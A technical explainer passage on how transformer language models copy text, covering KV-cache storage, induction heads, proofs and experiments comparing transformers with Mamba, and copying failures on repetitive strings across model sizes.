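Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and in each layer a token's key and value have 1,024 components apiece. That makes 65,536 numbers per token, 16 times as many as in a hidden state:

| | Numbers | Storage at 16 bits each |
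|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | 4,096 | 8 kB |
| Cache for one token | 65,536 | 131 kB |
| Cache for 1,000 tokens | 65.5 million | 131 MB |

The 1,000 tokens need only about 2 kB, at 17 bits each, so in principle one state has room for them all. In practice, the vectors that Kuratov and colleagues optimised for this model held at most 792 tokens of random words, even after a long search. The cache avoids this compression because it stores a record of each token at that token's position, and attention only has to find the right position.

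A larger model does not necessarily store more per layer. The keys and values in each layer of Llama 3.1 405B are the same size as those in the 8B model, and its cache is about four times as large only because it has more layers (126).

### Finding the token to copy

Transformers often copy text with a mechanism called an induction head. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as matching the text copied so far to its earlier occurrence and retrieving the token that came next. This takes two attention steps in different layers.

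Suppose the prompt is "tea milk salt bread", followed by a marker that means "copy", and the model has already written "tea milk". In an early layer, one head attends to the position just before each token and records what it finds there:

| Position | Token | Recorded previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | none |
| 2 | milk | tea |
| 3 | salt | milk |
| 4 | bread | salt |
| 5 | copy marker | bread |
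| 6 | tea | copy marker |
| 7 | milk | tea |

The model now has to predict what follows "milk" at position 7. In a later layer, a second head queries for a position whose recorded previous token is "milk". The key at position 3 matches, and its value carries "salt" to position 7. The model outputs "salt", which becomes position 8, and the same lookup then finds "bread". After "bread", the lookup finds the copy marker, and the model stops.

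This is non-self information arriving accurately. Attention outputs a weighted average, but the average can be almost entirely one token. If the matching position has a score of 10 and the other six visible positions have scores of 0, the softmax gives the match a weight of

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 6) = 0.9997.

With 1,000 visible positions, the same lead gives a weight of only 0.96, so a model needs a larger lead to copy longer texts as cleanly.

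The mechanism needs two layers because the second head can search for "milk" only after the first has recorded it. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a single layer whose position encoding depends only on the distance between tokens cannot copy every string made from two symbols, even if the strings are at most five symbols long. They also prove that two layers with rotary encodings can copy such strings up to a length that grows with the size of the weights.

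### Small models can copy very long strings

Matching one previous token fails if that token occurs twice. In "tea milk salt milk bread", both "salt" and "bread" follow "milk". A model can resolve this by matching the last two tokens, since "tea milk" and "salt milk" each occur only once.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this idea into a proof. They construct a two-layer transformer that matches the last n tokens and copies any string in which no sequence of n tokens occurs twice. Its width needs to grow only in proportion to n log D, where D is the number of different tokens. For a random string of length L, the chance of a repeated sequence is below

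L² / Dⁿ.

For 1,000 random letters, matching five letters gives a bound of 8.4%. Matching six lowers it to 0.3%, and matching ten lowers it to about one in 140 million. If the string is 26 times as long, L² grows by a factor of 26², so matching two more letters restores the original bound. The length a model can copy therefore grows exponentially with its width.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* reached a more pessimistic result about copying, but for a fixed model and arbitrary strings. The guarantee above is for models whose width grows slowly with string length, and it excludes strings with long repeats.

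Jelassi and colleagues contrast transformers with models such as Mamba, which update a single fixed-size state as they read and keep nothing else. The counting bound for a single hidden state therefore applies to the whole prompt. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the model must almost always fail to copy random strings much longer than that.

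### When copying reveals the contents of a state

For a fixed-state model, accurate copying of random tokens does show that the state held the whole text at once, provided the state cannot take in anything new during copying. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) met this condition in its single-layer experiments by freezing the state while the model reproduced the text.

Successful copying implies less about what a transformer's states hold. To copy 1,000 tokens, a transformer makes 1,000 separate lookups, and each receiving state needs to hold only the next token, about 17 bits. In the example, the state at "milk" must contain "salt" but need not contain "bread". A transformer can therefore copy perfectly even if, as Badger found, a decoder can read only a few tokens from the last-token state.

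An experimenter could test whether the last-token state held the whole prompt by blocking attention to the rest of the prompt as soon as copying began, leaving only the last token's keys and values. Badger's blank-copying goal imposed a similar restriction during training.

A model can fail a copying test even when its cache holds every token. It may attend to the wrong positions, or copy the text correctly and then not stop. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by scoring the copied tokens and the end marker separately, and by checking which positions receive attention.

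Tests on ordinary text need a further control, because a model can guess many words without copying them. Some tests also supply the correct earlier tokens at each step, which makes guessing easier. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* therefore compares the model's accuracy on a passage it has just read with its accuracy on the same passage when the source is absent, since only the difference is evidence of copying.

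### Trained transformers and fixed-state models

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models to learn the task. In a second test, the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on longer ones. As length increased, the accuracy of the Mamba models, which have a fixed-size state, fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. One transformer stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. Some of its heads could attend only to the last few positions, and the others could attend to the full context but had no position information, as in the proof.

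The researchers then planted repeated sequences in the strings to find out how this transformer worked. Repeats of up to four letters had little effect on accuracy, but repeats of five or more lowered it. The model had apparently learned to match about five letters at a time.

They also tested released Pythia transformers with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Mamba models of similar sizes. Both families were trained on the Pile and used the same tokenizer. The prompt contained two copies of a web passage and the first word of a third copy, which the model had to complete. Even the smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words reduced accuracy for both families, but more for the largest Mamba, which then copied none of the 300-token passages correctly.

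In the phone-book test, the prompt lists invented names and numbers, and the model has to give one person's number, so it needs only a small part of the input. With 70 or more entries, the 410-million-parameter Pythia did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. Pythia's access to earlier positions therefore mattered more than Mamba's sevenfold advantage in parameters. Mamba predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia did at a given size, so its weakness was not general.

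### Copying accuracy by model size

Wen and colleagues provide the best comparison of sizes within one design. They trained models of 350 million, 730 million and 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned each one to copy strings of two symbols, up to about 1,000 tokens long. These are the shares of strings that the models with rotary encodings copied exactly:

| Parameters | Training tokens | 1K long | 2K long | 4K long | Nested repeats, 1K long |
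|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 7 billion | 97.2% | 14.8% | 0% | 14.4% |
| 730 million | 15 billion | 97.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 15.5% |
| 730 million | 100 billion | 99.6% | 29.2% | 0% | 24.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 21.6% |

The last column uses a kind of string that was not in the fine-tuning data. Each string starts as one symbol and grows in steps, each of which joins two copies of the current string with a new random symbol between them. For example, 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. Long sequences therefore occur repeatedly.

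At the length used in fine-tuning, all the models were nearly perfect, so a larger model could do little better. At twice that length, the largest model did better than the two smaller ones. But the larger models had also trained on more text, and the 730-million-parameter model, when trained on 100 billion tokens, overtook the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Extra training can therefore explain the whole advantage. No model copied any string of 4,000 tokens.

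A change in how the models encode position had a much larger effect. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row number and a column number, starting a new row at every line break. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, the next token to copy is always a fixed number of columns away in the previous row, whatever the length of the string. The same four training runs then gave these results:

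| Parameters | Training tokens | 2K long | 4K long | 8K long | Nested repeats, 8K long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 7 billion | 69.2% | 33.4% | 2.4% | 36.4% |
| 730 million | 15 billion | 74.6% | 12.8% | 0% | 10.9% |
| 730 million | 100 billion | 96.3% | 72.8% | 15.8% | 100% |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% | 87.3% |

At 2,000 tokens, the smallest model now copied more than twice as many strings as the largest model with ordinary rotary encodings. The 1.4-billion-parameter model clearly did best on the long strings it was trained to copy, even compared with the smaller model trained on more text. The order was reversed on nested repeats. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size either, since the 730-million-parameter model with less training did worse than the 350-million one at 4,000 tokens.

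Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same copying data. It still made errors, even though it has nearly six times as many parameters as their largest model.

### Why repetition is hard

Strings of two symbols are hard to copy for a model that finds its place by matching recent tokens. Jelassi and colleagues' bound on copying error falls below 1% when the model matches six symbols in a string of 1,000 random letters, but it must match 27 in a string of 1,000 random zeros and ones.

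Leading models also have this weakness. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on binary strings and on lists of measurements to convert into Python. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones. The researchers also repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. Changing more symbols made the strings less predictable, but the models copied them more accurately.

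A storage limit would produce the opposite result, because a string made of one repeated block contains very little information and should be the easiest to hold. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with letters. The leading models they tested copied random strings of up to 3,000 characters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 *b*s, Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, produced 79,984 characters. In other trials it stopped too early or returned nothing.

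When every token in a sequence is the same, the hard part of copying it is stopping after the right number of tokens. One reason is representational collapse, in which the states for n and n + 1 repeated tokens become nearly identical.

Guo and colleagues also trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, including many with repeats. Near that length, a six-layer rotary transformer of width 512 copied 97% of random strings exactly, but only 26% of strings made of a single letter. Their own model had two layers and a width of 256, and it copied every string correctly. (They scored each prediction with the correct earlier letters supplied.)

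The smaller model finds its place differently. Its first layer can write each token's distance from the start of the string into its state as the remainders on division by 5, 7, 11 and 13, so distance 100 becomes 0, 2, 1 and 9. The second layer can then look for the position with the right remainders instead of matching letters. No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 have the same four remainders. The model's average accuracy on random strings was 98% between lengths 2,008 and 5,000, but it dropped to 0.35% at 5,008. At that length the tokens were still in the cache, but some positions had the same remainders. Such a sudden drop is strong evidence that the model used the remainders.

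*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures a more practical kind of copying, in which models have to reproduce a list of numbers in a program. On average across all models, they correctly reproduced 63% of the numbers in lists of 100, 16% in lists of 300 and 7% in lists of 500. The open model gpt-oss-120b made no errors on lists of 100, but no model produced a perfect list of 300 or 500. Some models that had done well on short lists reproduced none of the 500 numbers in more than half of their runs. This looks more like abandoning the task than gradually losing information, so the averages probably understate what the models could retrieve.

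### How much earlier positions add

Copying is unusual because the next token depends on one distant position. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied how information is spread over earlier positions when a model predicts ordinary web text. They used an eight-layer transformer of width 512 and divided the states at each layer into blocks of 16 positions. They trained one network to assign each block one of 1,024 codes, and another to assign one of 64 codes to the final state that determines the next token. They then estimated the mutual information between the two codes and divided it by the highest value in the experiment.

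The most recent block shared the most information with the final state, and the amount declined for earlier blocks but remained appreciable. This fits the idea that a model leaves most information about the text at its original positions and uses mainly the recent part.

Within the most recent block, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also asked what the first 15 positions add to the last one. They report a value of about 0.3, far below the value for the whole block, and conclude that most of the information comes from the last position. Their formula does not support this. Let A be the first 15 positions, B the last one and S the final state. The chain rule for mutual information is

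I(A, B; S) = I(B; S) + I(A; S | B).

What A adds to B is the total minus I(B; S). The published formula instead subtracts I(A; S), which gives what B adds to A. If the whole block had a value of 0.9 and the first 15 positions alone had 0.6, the formula would give 0.3 for the last position's extra contribution. The first 15 positions would then account for most of the information, the reverse of the published conclusion. A simple misprint is unlikely, because the paper explains how it approximates I(A; S).

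The codes are also too coarse for the estimates to show whether any particular token is recoverable. A choice among 64 codes contains at most 6 bits, but identifying an arbitrary Llama token takes 17 bits.

A comparison of more than ten model sizes suggests that larger models hold more information at some earlier positions, but don't necessarily use it there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui had Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models complete rhyming couplets. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and the signal became stronger with size in all three families. But when Ma and Rui altered the states at that point, they found that the rhyme depended on them only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models may have used attention to look up the word that determined the rhyme, but only once the rhyme was needed.
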